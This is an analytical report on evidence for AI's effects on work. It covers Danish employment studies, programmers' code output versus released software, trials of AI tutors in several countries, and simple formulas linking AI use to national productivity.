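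Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that comparing adopters with non-adopters also has problems. An employer that stops hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work soon may count as a non-adopter. In the Danish comparison, nearly half of the control group, workers who were not encouraged to use chatbots, had used them anyway. Both problems would make a real effect look smaller.

A later working paper from the Danish central bank, *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), did find an effect on employment at firms that adopted AI. It compared employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 with each firm's earlier trend. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen 11% further below trend than at firms that did not adopt. The shortfall came entirely from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired fewer people but did not lay more off. Adopters'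 employment was 25% below trend in occupations exposed to AI and 7% below in other occupations. The study found no effect on wages.

The later date probably explains part of the difference. The adopters were only 6% behind after two years, and Humlum and Vestergaard's records stop earlier, in December 2024. Their survey also sampled workers, so it probably gave more weight to large workplaces, where Bonin and colleagues found no effect. But firms that were growing unusually fast when they adopted AI might have slowed down anyway, and the newer method, which compares firms with their own past growth, would count this as an effect of AI.

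The two Danish studies agree that adoption explains at most a small part of the wider decline. Bonin and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the jobs lost in exposed industries to adoption. Adoption can both raise and lower employment, as Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) assume in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand*, a study of 41 countries. A firm that becomes more productive may want more staff overall, but fewer for the tasks that AI takes over.

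Total Danish employment shows no clear effect of AI so far. According to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026), Signe Krogstrup, a governor of the central bank, concluded that people who might have joined the adopting firms had found work elsewhere. Humlum and Vestergaard's comparison of users' pay cannot show whether those jobs were as good, because it includes only people who were working in one of the 11 occupations in mid-2024. It would leave out, for example, a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but took a job in a shop.

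## Programmers: code written and software released

Programmers use AI more than almost any other workers, and their work leaves a dated record at every stage, so researchers can compare how much they use AI with how much they produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which more than 70% of developers reported using AI daily, while Gallup's figure for all American employees is 16%. Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic, compared with about five and a half hours for Americans who use generative AI at work. With these tools, programmers write several times as much code but release only somewhat more software, and people don't appear to be using more software.

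### How code becomes software

Programmers keep a project's files in a repository, and many store their repositories on GitHub, a website that Microsoft owns. When a programmer finishes a small set of related changes, she saves them with a short description as a commit. Uploading one or more commits to GitHub is called a push. To get her changes into the shared version of the project, she opens a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can inspect and comment on. If they accept it, they merge the changes into the project. If the changes later cause trouble, someone can undo them with another change, called a revert. From time to time the team publishes a release, a numbered version of the project that users can download.

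A team working on a calendar app might write 2,000 lines of code in a month, save them in 40 commits, open ten pull requests, merge nine and publish one release, which 10,000 people download. People outside the team benefit only from the release. If AI doubled the lines and commits, the team might still publish one release, and the same 10,000 people might download it.

### Activity on GitHub

Microsoft counted 380 million pushes to GitHub in the first quarter of 2026, 78% more than the 213 million a year earlier. New repositories rose by 45%, from 14.7 million to 21.3 million. AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. Their pull requests rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026.

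That is a 28-fold increase in ten months, but it starts from a month when these tools had barely appeared. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) reports that on 19 May 2025 GitHub introduced an agent that opens pull requests by itself. OpenAI's Codex agent dates from the same month. Microsoft's report also wrongly describes merged pull requests as a measure of how often people download code. They are changes that programmers accept into a project, so the increase shows that agents are contributing more code, not whether more people are using the results.

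Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), which summarises a filing with the American securities regulator. The share alone does not show how much more the engineers produce. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day. If she now writes ten and Claude writes 90, Claude's share is 90% and the total hasn't changed. If she still writes 100 and Claude adds 900, the share is again 90%, but the total is ten times larger.

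The filing also states that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic's staff do not seem to regard code as a good measure of their output. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company polled 130 of its research staff in the second quarter, when the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code as in 2024. The median respondent estimated that output had risen only about fourfold.

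*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) finds gains outside programming, including more closed sales per salesperson and more contracts processed. But it also finds that people can't keep up with what their agents write. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read it all.

Programmers who use AI more do not necessarily gain more from it. For *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a program to recognise AI-written code and ran it on more than 30 million commits by about 160,000 developers. They estimate that AI writes 29% of new functions (small units of code) in the programming language Python in the United States. Less experienced programmers used AI most, but the productivity gains went to experienced ones, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding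 not equal among users*.

### A company that ordered twice the output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. He and colleagues obtained the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

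To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after she started using it with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. By this method, AI raised pull requests per developer to about 1.5 times their earlier level. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once in early 2026, and AI may have caused some of that too, for example through better models that everyone could use. The effect could therefore be between 1.5 times and the full 2.1 times. Two stricter methods, which compare new users only with people who had not yet started, give average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero.

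The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not get their higher number of pull requests by splitting work into smaller pieces. The number of new features per developer also roughly doubled. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The heaviest AI users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing, but productive people may also find more uses for AI.

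The company's measure of success did not cover code review, in which colleagues inspect a change before accepting it. Pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The company filled much of the gap with AI reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the order | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment by a reviewing person | 39% | 21% |
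| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weaker evidence against slower damage, because someone has to notice a fault before undoing the change that caused it, and people were now reading less of the code. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than new features. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

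Reviewers elsewhere are also doing less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the code of 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a small number of very prolific AI users probably account for it. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell for both kinds of pull request.

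The software company's extra output came with higher spending on Claude Code, which rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The AI cost of each pull request rose more than tenfold. The spending may still be worthwhile. If a developer costs the company $15,000 a month, AI covers its cost once it makes her about 6% more productive, provided that the extra work is worth as much as the old.

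This company was close to an ideal setting for AI, since it didn't limit developers' spending on the tools and had a lot of new code. In repositories created since 2022, developers who started using AI opened 44% more pull requests. In older repositories the gain was 12%, which is too small to distinguish from zero in these data.

### Where the gain shrinks

Demirer and colleagues traced the gain from lines of code to releases. They combined the public records of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with Microsoft's data on who used its AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared how the activity of the two changed over the next 30 weeks. They chose matches from a year earlier because many people who seemed not to use AI in 2025 were probably using it privately.

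The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types. Supervised agents write and edit files while the programmer watches, and independent agents take on a whole task and submit a pull request. The table gives the percentage increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Independent agents | All three added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
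| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 150% |
| Repositories worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | none | 30% |

The most quoted result is that commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Both numbers are sums of separate estimates. The autocomplete estimates come from people who adopted it in 2022, and the agent estimates from people who adopted agents in 2025, so the researchers did not observe a 180% rise in commits in any one group of developers.

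The 180% is also an average of each developer's own percentage change, which gives a lot of weight to people who had been doing little. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but their combined commits rise by only 11%. Demirer and colleagues report the gains for four groups of developers, ranked by how active they were before. Weighting the groups by their earlier commits gives a total increase of roughly 100%.

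People might take up a new tool just when they are about to get busy, which would make the tool look more useful than it is. To test for this, the researchers applied the same method to Docker, a popular programming tool that doesn't involve AI. Docker's adopters made 23% more commits in the long run, compared with 109% more for adopters of supervised agents. The researchers' estimate for autocomplete is also close to the 26% increase that earlier randomized experiments found.

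To explain the shrinking gain, Demirer and colleagues treat software as a chain of stages. Each stage combines what the previous one produced with human effort, such as reviewing, testing and deciding what belongs together. If people do the same amount of this work as before, extra code helps less and less. They fit the following formula to the autocomplete figures, with each gain written as a multiple of the earlier level:

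gain at one stage = [0.75 × (gain at the previous stage)⁻³ + 0.25]^(−1/3)

Autocomplete raised lines of code to 3.28 times their earlier level. Applying the formula to that figure, and then to each result in turn, gives the following multiples, with measured figures in brackets: 1.55 for files (1.51), 1.30 for commits (1.36), 1.19 for pull requests (1.11), 1.13 for repositories (1.14) and 1.09 for releases (1.10). The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. This elasticity measures how well more of one input can make up for a lack of another, and a value well below 1 means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort.

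The formula implies that even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%, the same as autocomplete did. This estimate depends on the assumptions as much as on the data, because the researchers chose the two parameters to match these same figures and held human effort at each stage constant. In practice, a programmer who spends less time typing can spend more time reviewing. Agents also did better than the formula predicts, presumably because they help with later stages such as preparing pull requests. If future tools can handle more of the stages, more of the gain should reach users.

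Code review is a plausible bottleneck, consistent with the overloaded reviewers at the software company. But Demirer and colleagues did not measure time spent on review, so they can't separate its effect from that of other human work, such as testing or deciding what to build.

### More apps, but no more use

More releases would benefit the public only if people used them, so Demirer and colleagues counted new products in four online software stores. On Apple's App Store, new apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome browser extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. After years of decline, new apps on Google's Play Store recovered from 42,000 a month to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, showed little change.

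The number of new products grew, but their total use did not. The researchers added up the downloads each month's new apps received in their first three months, using ratings for Apple because they could not see its downloads. The totals stayed flat on the two phone stores and kept falling on Chrome's. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings in their first three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

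Demirer and colleagues conclude from these shares that the extra apps were not serving small groups of users better. That seems too strong. The share of apps with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, but the number of such apps would still have risen if the total grew by more than half, and Apple's monthly total had at least doubled by April 2026. More apps may therefore have found a small audience, even though apps attracted no more use in total.

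AI may also not be the cause of every increase in releases. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) examines Python packages, reusable pieces of code that programmers publish for each other. Packages first published in 2014 averaged six releases in their first year, while those first published after ChatGPT's launch averaged 13. But the average had already reached ten in 2019, before modern AI coding tools existed, so much of the increase must have other causes.

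### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

All of these studies compare people who chose to use AI with others who did not. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, ran a randomized trial instead. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 39%.

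The developers had expected AI to speed them up, as Fortune reported, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20% of their time. In fact it had slowed them down. A task that took 100 minutes without AI would have taken them about 119 minutes with it, but they would have remembered it as about 80. Working with AI may have felt faster because it took less effort. Many surveys of the wider workforce also rely on people's own estimates of the time AI saves them.

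The result applies to a narrow setting, since the programmers knew their projects well, which left little for AI to add. As He and colleagues note, it fits their own finding of small gains in older code. The tools also date from early 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since.

Even accurate estimates of time saved can be misleading. Suppose an engineer uses AI to build a dashboard in one hour that would otherwise have taken ten. She has saved nine hours only if she would have built it anyway. Otherwise, her net gain is the value of the dashboard minus the value of the hour she spent. Epoch AI treats its estimates of time saved as an upper limit because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different. Technical workers seem to recognise this. In a METR survey of 349 of them in early 2026, the median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4-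 to 2-fold gain in the value of their work.

### The disappearing comparison group

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time the original developers seemed to be 18% faster with AI and the new ones 4% faster, but the uncertainty ranges for both groups include a 9% slowdown. METR considers these results very weak evidence, because AI had become so popular with programmers that the trial no longer worked as intended.

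Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put others off. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% admitted holding back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Several worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to record how long a task had taken.

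These choices leave the largest gains out of the measurement. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. Using AI on everything would save 10 of her 40 hours, or 25%. If she withholds three of the tasks AI would speed up, the trial covers 28 hours of work, of which AI saves four, and the measured gain is 14%.

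*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found signs of this pattern in the tasks developers did submit. AI made developers 6% faster overall, but 12% faster on tasks they had expected it to shorten substantially. METR concludes that its estimates probably understate the true gain, though it can't tell by how much.

Other researchers face the same difficulty. After one new model came out in February 2026, He and colleagues had only 36 developers left who worked without AI, too few to show whether the model had helped. Demirer and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing adopters with developers from the previous year, but this method works less well each year because the earlier developers also used more AI. Developers in 2024 had fewer AI tools than those in 2025, but a similar study of 2027 adopters would have to compare them with the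 heavy users of 2026.

METR is considering several alternatives, each with a drawback. Setting fixed tasks would prevent developers from choosing their own but make the work less realistic. If each person were assigned to use AI for everything or for nothing, even more people would probably refuse to join, though paying more for a shorter and stricter trial might persuade them. Researchers have the most trouble measuring what difference a tool makes when nearly everyone uses it.

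### What releases and downloads miss

The small rise in releases probably understates the benefit, because much software never reaches a public store. If an insurer's programmers build a better system for handling claims, its staff and customers gain, but no download figure changes. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they could not cover software that companies make for their own use. Small programs that people make only for themselves would not show up either. They also counted only new apps, so they would miss improvements to an app that millions of people already have.

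The number of releases also doesn't measure their size. A team that publishes an update every month has twelve releases a year whether each contains two improvements or four. The 30% figure leaves out every developer who had published nothing in the weeks before adopting AI, including anyone for whom AI made a first release possible.

Quality is harder still to observe. The researchers could judge it only from ratings and downloads, which may not rise when a program crashes less often. These measures could also overstate quality, since faults that reviewers miss today may take up programmers' time for years.

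Some benefits may come later. New apps had only three months to find users, which may not be enough. The developers in the study adopted their agents in 2025, and the effect of Claude Code on early adopters' commits rose sharply after a new model came out that November. Newer models may have raised it further.

Employers seem to want more of what programmers produce. Microsoft reports that the number of software developers in the United States rose by 8.5% in 2025 to a record of about 2.2 million, and that it was about 4% higher in March 2026 than a year before. If AI makes software cheaper, companies may order more of it and need more programmers, although the economy or investment in AI itself could also explain the increase. Employers hire programmers whose work they expect to be worth the salary, including work on internal systems that GitHub's public records and the app stores don't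 cover.

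## AI tutors: access, use and learning

Schoolwork is meant to teach pupils to do things without help, so an essay or a solved equation is worth little in itself, whereas working code is useful to a company whoever wrote it. Tutoring and teaching make up about a tenth of ChatGPT messages, and some schools and universities now give their students an AI tutor. A usage figure for such a tutor does not separate how many pupils are offered it, how many use it, and how much they learn from it. Trials published in 2026 measured these separately, and their results range from a clear gain to an apparent loss.

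### From an offer to an average gain

Researchers usually report learning in standard deviations, which measure how spread out the scores are. On a test with an average of 60 marks and a standard deviation of 12, about two-thirds of pupils score between 48 and 72. A gain of 0.25 standard deviations on this test is 3 marks, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

Suppose a school offers a tutor to 100 pupils, 20 of them use it, and each of the 20 gains 3 marks. The total gain is 60 marks, or 0.6 marks for each of the 100 pupils, which is 0.05 standard deviations. This is the intention-to-treat effect:

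effect of the offer = share who use the tutor × average gain per user = 20% × 0.25 = 0.05

The effect would also be 0.05 if all 100 pupils used the tutor and gained 0.05 each. A school trying to improve the result needs to know which case it is in. Getting more pupils to use the tutor will help if it is good and few use it, but will achieve little if it is weak and everyone already does.

The share of pupils who use an AI tutor depends on what counts as use. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes Goblins, an AI maths tutor that schools in Deer Valley, Arizona, rolled out to 6,000 pupils. Half of them solved at least two problems a week with it, but only 6% used it for half an hour a week or more. Such a low share is typical of educational software, and researchers call it the "five-percent problem". Pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard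 deviations higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who used Goblins less or not at all. Use was not randomly assigned, so the heavier users may already have been keener on maths.

### Sierra Leone: heavy use and a clear gain

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 pupils in 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. The researchers gave every maths teacher the same one-day training, then randomly chose 24 of the 48 classrooms to use Guided Learning, a setting in which Gemini responds mostly with questions instead of solutions. For eight weeks, teachers in those classrooms used it in half of their maths lessons. In these lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked in pairs on a shared device, and the class then discussed what they had learned.

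Each pupil was meant to get 12 hours with the tutor, and 69% did. Pupils in the Guided Learning classrooms gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, with an uncertainty range of 0.03 to 0.49. That average includes pupils who missed many lessons.

Google also reports a gain of 0.38 for pupils who completed 12 hours. This is close to 0.258 ÷ 0.69, which reverses the formula above and assumes that pupils who did less than 12 hours gained nothing. Google's separate estimate of 0.016 per hour implies a gain of about 0.19 for 12 hours. The lower figure is probably more accurate for a pupil who did exactly 12 hours, because many classes did far more.

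Pupils with higher starting scores gained more, with the effect rising by 0.195 for each standard deviation. A pupil who started at the average gained about 0.26, compared with about 0.45 for one who started a standard deviation above it and about 0.06 for one who started a standard deviation below it.

Google equates the average gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. The figure is large partly because pupils there typically progress slowly. Accelerate, the non-profit that commissioned the Arizona study, equated 0.11 standard deviations with about three months of learning. At that rate, the Sierra Leonean gain would be about seven months.

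The sessions replaced ordinary maths lessons, so lesson time did not increase. But the classrooms with Gemini also had tablets or computers, pair work and a set lesson structure, and a monitor at each school kept the devices working. The result is therefore evidence for the whole package, and Google's own report describes the teachers' part as just as essential as Gemini's.

### Tennessee: wide access and little conversation

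In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed pupils in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, over two school years. The pupils were behind in maths and already attended daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two year groups to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, with its AI tutor Khanmigo one click away. Khanmigo gives hints and asks questions but withholds answers.

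Being in a year group chosen to use Khanmigo raised maths scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. This average is diluted because it includes pupils who left the remedial sessions once their scores were good enough. By the last term, 40% of the sample had left. Oreopoulos and Low kept them in the calculation because excluding pupils whom the programme had helped enough to leave would have understated its effect. They estimate a gain of 0.14 standard deviations for a full year of active participation.

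In the second year, 96% of pupils sent the tutor, Khanmigo, at least one message, but the median pupil messaged it on only a third of the days she practised and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which she made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning, and most of the rest were very short answers or clicks on suggested prompts. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically on the exercise page, but this had no detectable effect on how often pupils wrote to it.

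The gain probably came mostly from the extra practice, since earlier studies of Khan Academy without an AI tutor imply about the same gain per hour. Those studies were not randomized, so Khanmigo may still have contributed something. A third set of year groups with Khan Academy but no tutor would have shown whether it did. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the tutor's effect, with a short experiment in the same district that varied access to an AI tutor. It found only marginally significant gains on a later test, and these appeared when the tutor was part of a routine that required pupils to get several answers right in a row.

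Sal Khan, Khan Academy's founder, writes in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that he wants to "anchor on" the 0.14 figure. Khan Academy did not design or run the trial. The figure is a fair estimate for pupils who took part all year, but it measures the effect of the whole programme, not of the AI alone. According to Chalkbeat, Khan had earlier called the AI tutor a "non-event" for most students.

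A small gain can still be good value. The programme cost about $15 per pupil per year, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars and raises scores by about 0.3 standard deviations. The control pupils were getting remedial maths too, and 14 of the 18 schools used other practice software in those sessions, so the gain of 0.06 to 0.08 is measured against a reasonable alternative.

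The quality of the AI tutor's conversation may not be the main obstacle. In *StudentBench* (2026), people preparing for the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate study, improved as much with an AI tutor as with a human one. Those participants had come to be tutored, whereas the Tennessee pupils had to decide to ask for help each time they got stuck.

### Maryland: little use and a large loss

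The University of Maryland built its own AI tutor and tested it before offering it to all 40,000 students. Its researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add the tutor to their courses in autumn 2025. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) reports the results for 2,379 students. In comparisons between sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the tutor. Recorded participation in online course activities, such as quizzes and discussions, was 0.90 standard deviations lower. Across all the courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower with the tutor, a difference less clearly distinguishable from chance.

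The loss is hard to explain by the tutor's effect on its users. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) points out that only about 15% of students with access ever opened the tutor, and about 40% of those did so only once. If the tutor affected only the students who used it, their average loss would be 0.37 ÷ 0.15, or about 2.5 standard deviations, enough to take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%. Even if twice as many students used it in the matched sections, their average loss would be more than one standard deviation.

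Either the offer affected students who never opened the tutor, or something else differed between the two groups of instructors. Liu and colleagues point to the wider AI environment around the trial. Students may, for instance, have taken the official tutor as a sign that using any chatbot for coursework was acceptable. Chance could also explain the results, because with only 15 instructors on each side, a few strict markers or a few courses with little online activity could change the averages a lot. Bartanen thinks readers could reasonably dismiss the findings, which goes a little far because the fall in participation was large in both comparisons. Still, the trial is weak evidence that using an AI tutor lowers grades.

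It is also weak evidence about tutoring. The software could answer directly or guide students towards an answer, and only two instructors had the guiding mode on at the end of the term. In about 74% of requests, students sought information, explanations or solutions, and in 0.7% they asked for feedback on their own work.

In a randomized trial across 19 universities, AI tools designed by instructors improved students' learning (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026).

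### Scores with the tool and without it

Pupils who do well with a chatbot's help may not be able to do the same work without it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) tested this with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey. One group practised maths with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and another used a version that drew on teachers' input to give hints instead of answers. A control group had only its usual materials, such as textbooks. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

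KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils using the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than the control group, and those using the hint-giving version solved 127% more. But on the exam, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the control group, and those who had used the hint-giving version scored about the same. Practice scores alone would have suggested that both chatbots were very effective.

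Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the pupils did not notice the harm to their learning, and that their sense of how much they had learned did not match their results. A satisfaction survey would therefore have been as misleading as the practice scores.

Both chatbots ran on GPT-4, a 2023 model that made many maths mistakes, and some pupils copied its wrong answers. Current models seldom get school maths wrong, so this part of the harm has probably shrunk, but pupils who copy correct answers still miss the practice. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools many earlier studies, found no significant difference between model versions, though the versions it discusses, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, are both old.

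Ordinary chatbots do not always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 American undergraduates spent up to 35 minutes studying an unfamiliar topic and writing an essay about it. Some could use any AI tool, and about 70% of those did. They scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than the others on a test straight afterwards and 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) higher a week later, both times without AI. They also wrote better essays a week later, again without AI.

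Results differed with how students used the chatbot. Those who asked it to explain things kept their advantage, while those who had it write the essay handed in better work on the day but wrote no better than the control group a week later. This comparison fits the Turkish result but is only suggestive, because students chose how to use the chatbot and only 9% of AI users, about seven people, mainly had it do the writing.

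The two experiments gave learners different incentives to take shortcuts. Contractor and Reyes tied students' pay to their performance and gave both groups the same time limit. In normal homework, a student who finishes early can stop, saving time but learning less. Their trial therefore shows what a chatbot can add to an hour of study, but not whether students with a chatbot will study for as long as they would without one.

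Stricter limits on a chatbot do not always help students learn. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, found that access to an AI tutor raised exam scores by 0.23 standard deviations among 334 university students. Students with unrestricted access did better than those who first had to read on their own. The students were adults who were paid for good exam results, and they may have needed less protection from shortcuts than teenagers doing practice problems.

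### Why similar use gives different results

Learning can improve, stay the same or decline at the same level of chatbot use. The Turkish experiment is the clearest example, because two randomly chosen groups had a chatbot for the same practice and only one did worse on the exam. Comparisons between trials are less reliable because the trials differ in several ways.

| Trial | Length | Use of the AI | Effect on scores or grades, in standard deviations |
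|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Sierra Leone | Eight weeks | 69% reached 12 hours | +0.26 |
| Oreopoulos and Low, Tennessee | Two school years | 96% tried it, most used it little | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
| Liu and colleagues, Maryland | One term | About 15% ever used it | −0.37 |
| Contractor and Reyes, Middlebury College | 35 minutes | About 70% used it | +0.21 a week later |

Supervision is the most plausible reason for the difference between Sierra Leone and Tennessee. Teachers in Sierra Leone built lessons around the tutor, whereas pupils in Tennessee practised in supervised sessions but decided for themselves whether to consult it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) describes a British trial of 165 pupils with closer supervision, in which expert human tutors checked every message the AI drafted and could rewrite it before the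 pupil saw it. Pupils did at least as well as with human tutors alone, but checking every message removes much of the saving that makes AI tutors attractive.

Making pupils use software more does not guarantee that they learn more. Oreopoulos and Low cite an American study in which human tutors encouraged children to use a reading programme. The children used it more, but their reading scores did not improve.

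The net gain from a tutor also depends on the teaching students would otherwise get, so the same tutor could help a lot in one place and only a little in another. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, so half a week's maths lessons there may have been easier to improve on than remedial classes in Tennessee.

Short trials may overstate a tutor's benefits, because pupils may be excited about a new tool and researchers usually test them soon after they use it. In Tennessee, however, the gains were larger in the second year, when pupils practised more. Nobody has yet shown whether the Sierra Leonean gain lasts, because the pupils took their final test as the trial ended.

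Google led the research on its own product, so it had an interest in a good result. It registered its analysis plan in advance, and an outside firm wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. These precautions make a biased result less likely, but they don't show whether other teachers would get the same gain without a monitor at every school. Maryland's researchers had no obvious reason to want a bad result, since they were testing their own university's tutor and the university's provost co-wrote the paper.

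## From usage to national productivity

Economists estimate AI's effect on a whole economy by multiplying a few numbers, starting with how much work people do with AI. Published estimates range from less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra growth a year to nearly two points. Most of that difference comes from inputs that can't be measured from usage data.

### The formula

gain in productivity = share of work done with AI × proportional saving on that work × labour's share of costs

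Suppose businesses spend $100 on production, including $60 on labour. If people do 5% of the work with AI, that work costs $3. If AI makes it 30% cheaper, businesses save $0.90, so the same output costs 0.9% less. This matches the formula, 0.05 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.9%.

The result is a gain in total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labour and capital used to produce it. Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, usually rises by more, because firms invest more when work becomes more productive. The multiplication is based on Hulten's theorem (1978), which states that in an efficient economy a small cost saving in one activity raises total productivity in proportion to that activity's share of output.

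Usage data can supply only the first factor, and user counts can't supply even that because they don't measure hours. The saving has to come from trials, workers' own estimates or an AI model's judgement. Labour's share comes from national accounts and is the least disputed input, though it varies too. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) put it at 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since its series began in 1947, while many economists use a conventional 60%.

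### Hours that workers say they save

Bick, Blandin and Deming surveyed workers in November 2024 and asked how much time generative AI had saved them in the previous week (*The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, 2025). Users reported saving an average of 5.4% of their hours, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. The average across all workers, including non-users, was 1.4%. Bick and colleagues estimate that this saving corresponds to 1.1% higher productivity.

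Much of the average saving of 2.2 hours a week comes from a minority. According to ITIF's *Frequent Generative AI Users Report Saving Hours Weekly at Work* (2025), 20.5% of these users reported saving four hours or more, which contributes at least 0.8 hours to the average.

The survey in effect measures the first two factors of the formula together. Bick and colleagues calculate that workers are 33% more productive in each hour they spend with generative AI. At that rate, workers would need to use it for about 4.2% of hours to save 1.4% of all hours. This is within the range of 1.3% to 5.4% that Bick and colleagues derived from separate questions about use.

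The 1.1% is the total gain since generative AI arrived, not a yearly growth rate. AI's contribution to yearly growth depends on how much the time saving changes. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, a series from the same survey, rose from 1.62% of all working hours in the first quarter of 2025 to 2.16% a year later. If workers turned all the additional time into equally valuable output, AI added about half a percentage point to productivity growth that year.

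In the same figures, workers reported saving about a third of an hour for each hour they used AI in both late 2024 and 2026 (in 2026, 2.2% of hours saved against 6.3% spent using it), even though AI models improved enormously in between. Workers may have moved on to harder tasks, where AI helps less. They may also be answering by a rule of thumb, which would be more worrying, since the programmers in METR's trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

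### Acemoglu's forecast

In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu published a forecast in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* that sceptics still quote. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out its inputs. Tasks that AI could affect make up 20% of the economy, and within ten years firms would find it profitable to use AI on 23% of those tasks, or 4.6% of the economy. AI would cut labour costs on those tasks by 27%. Labour makes up 53.5% of their cost, so their total cost would fall by 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain in total factor productivity of 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

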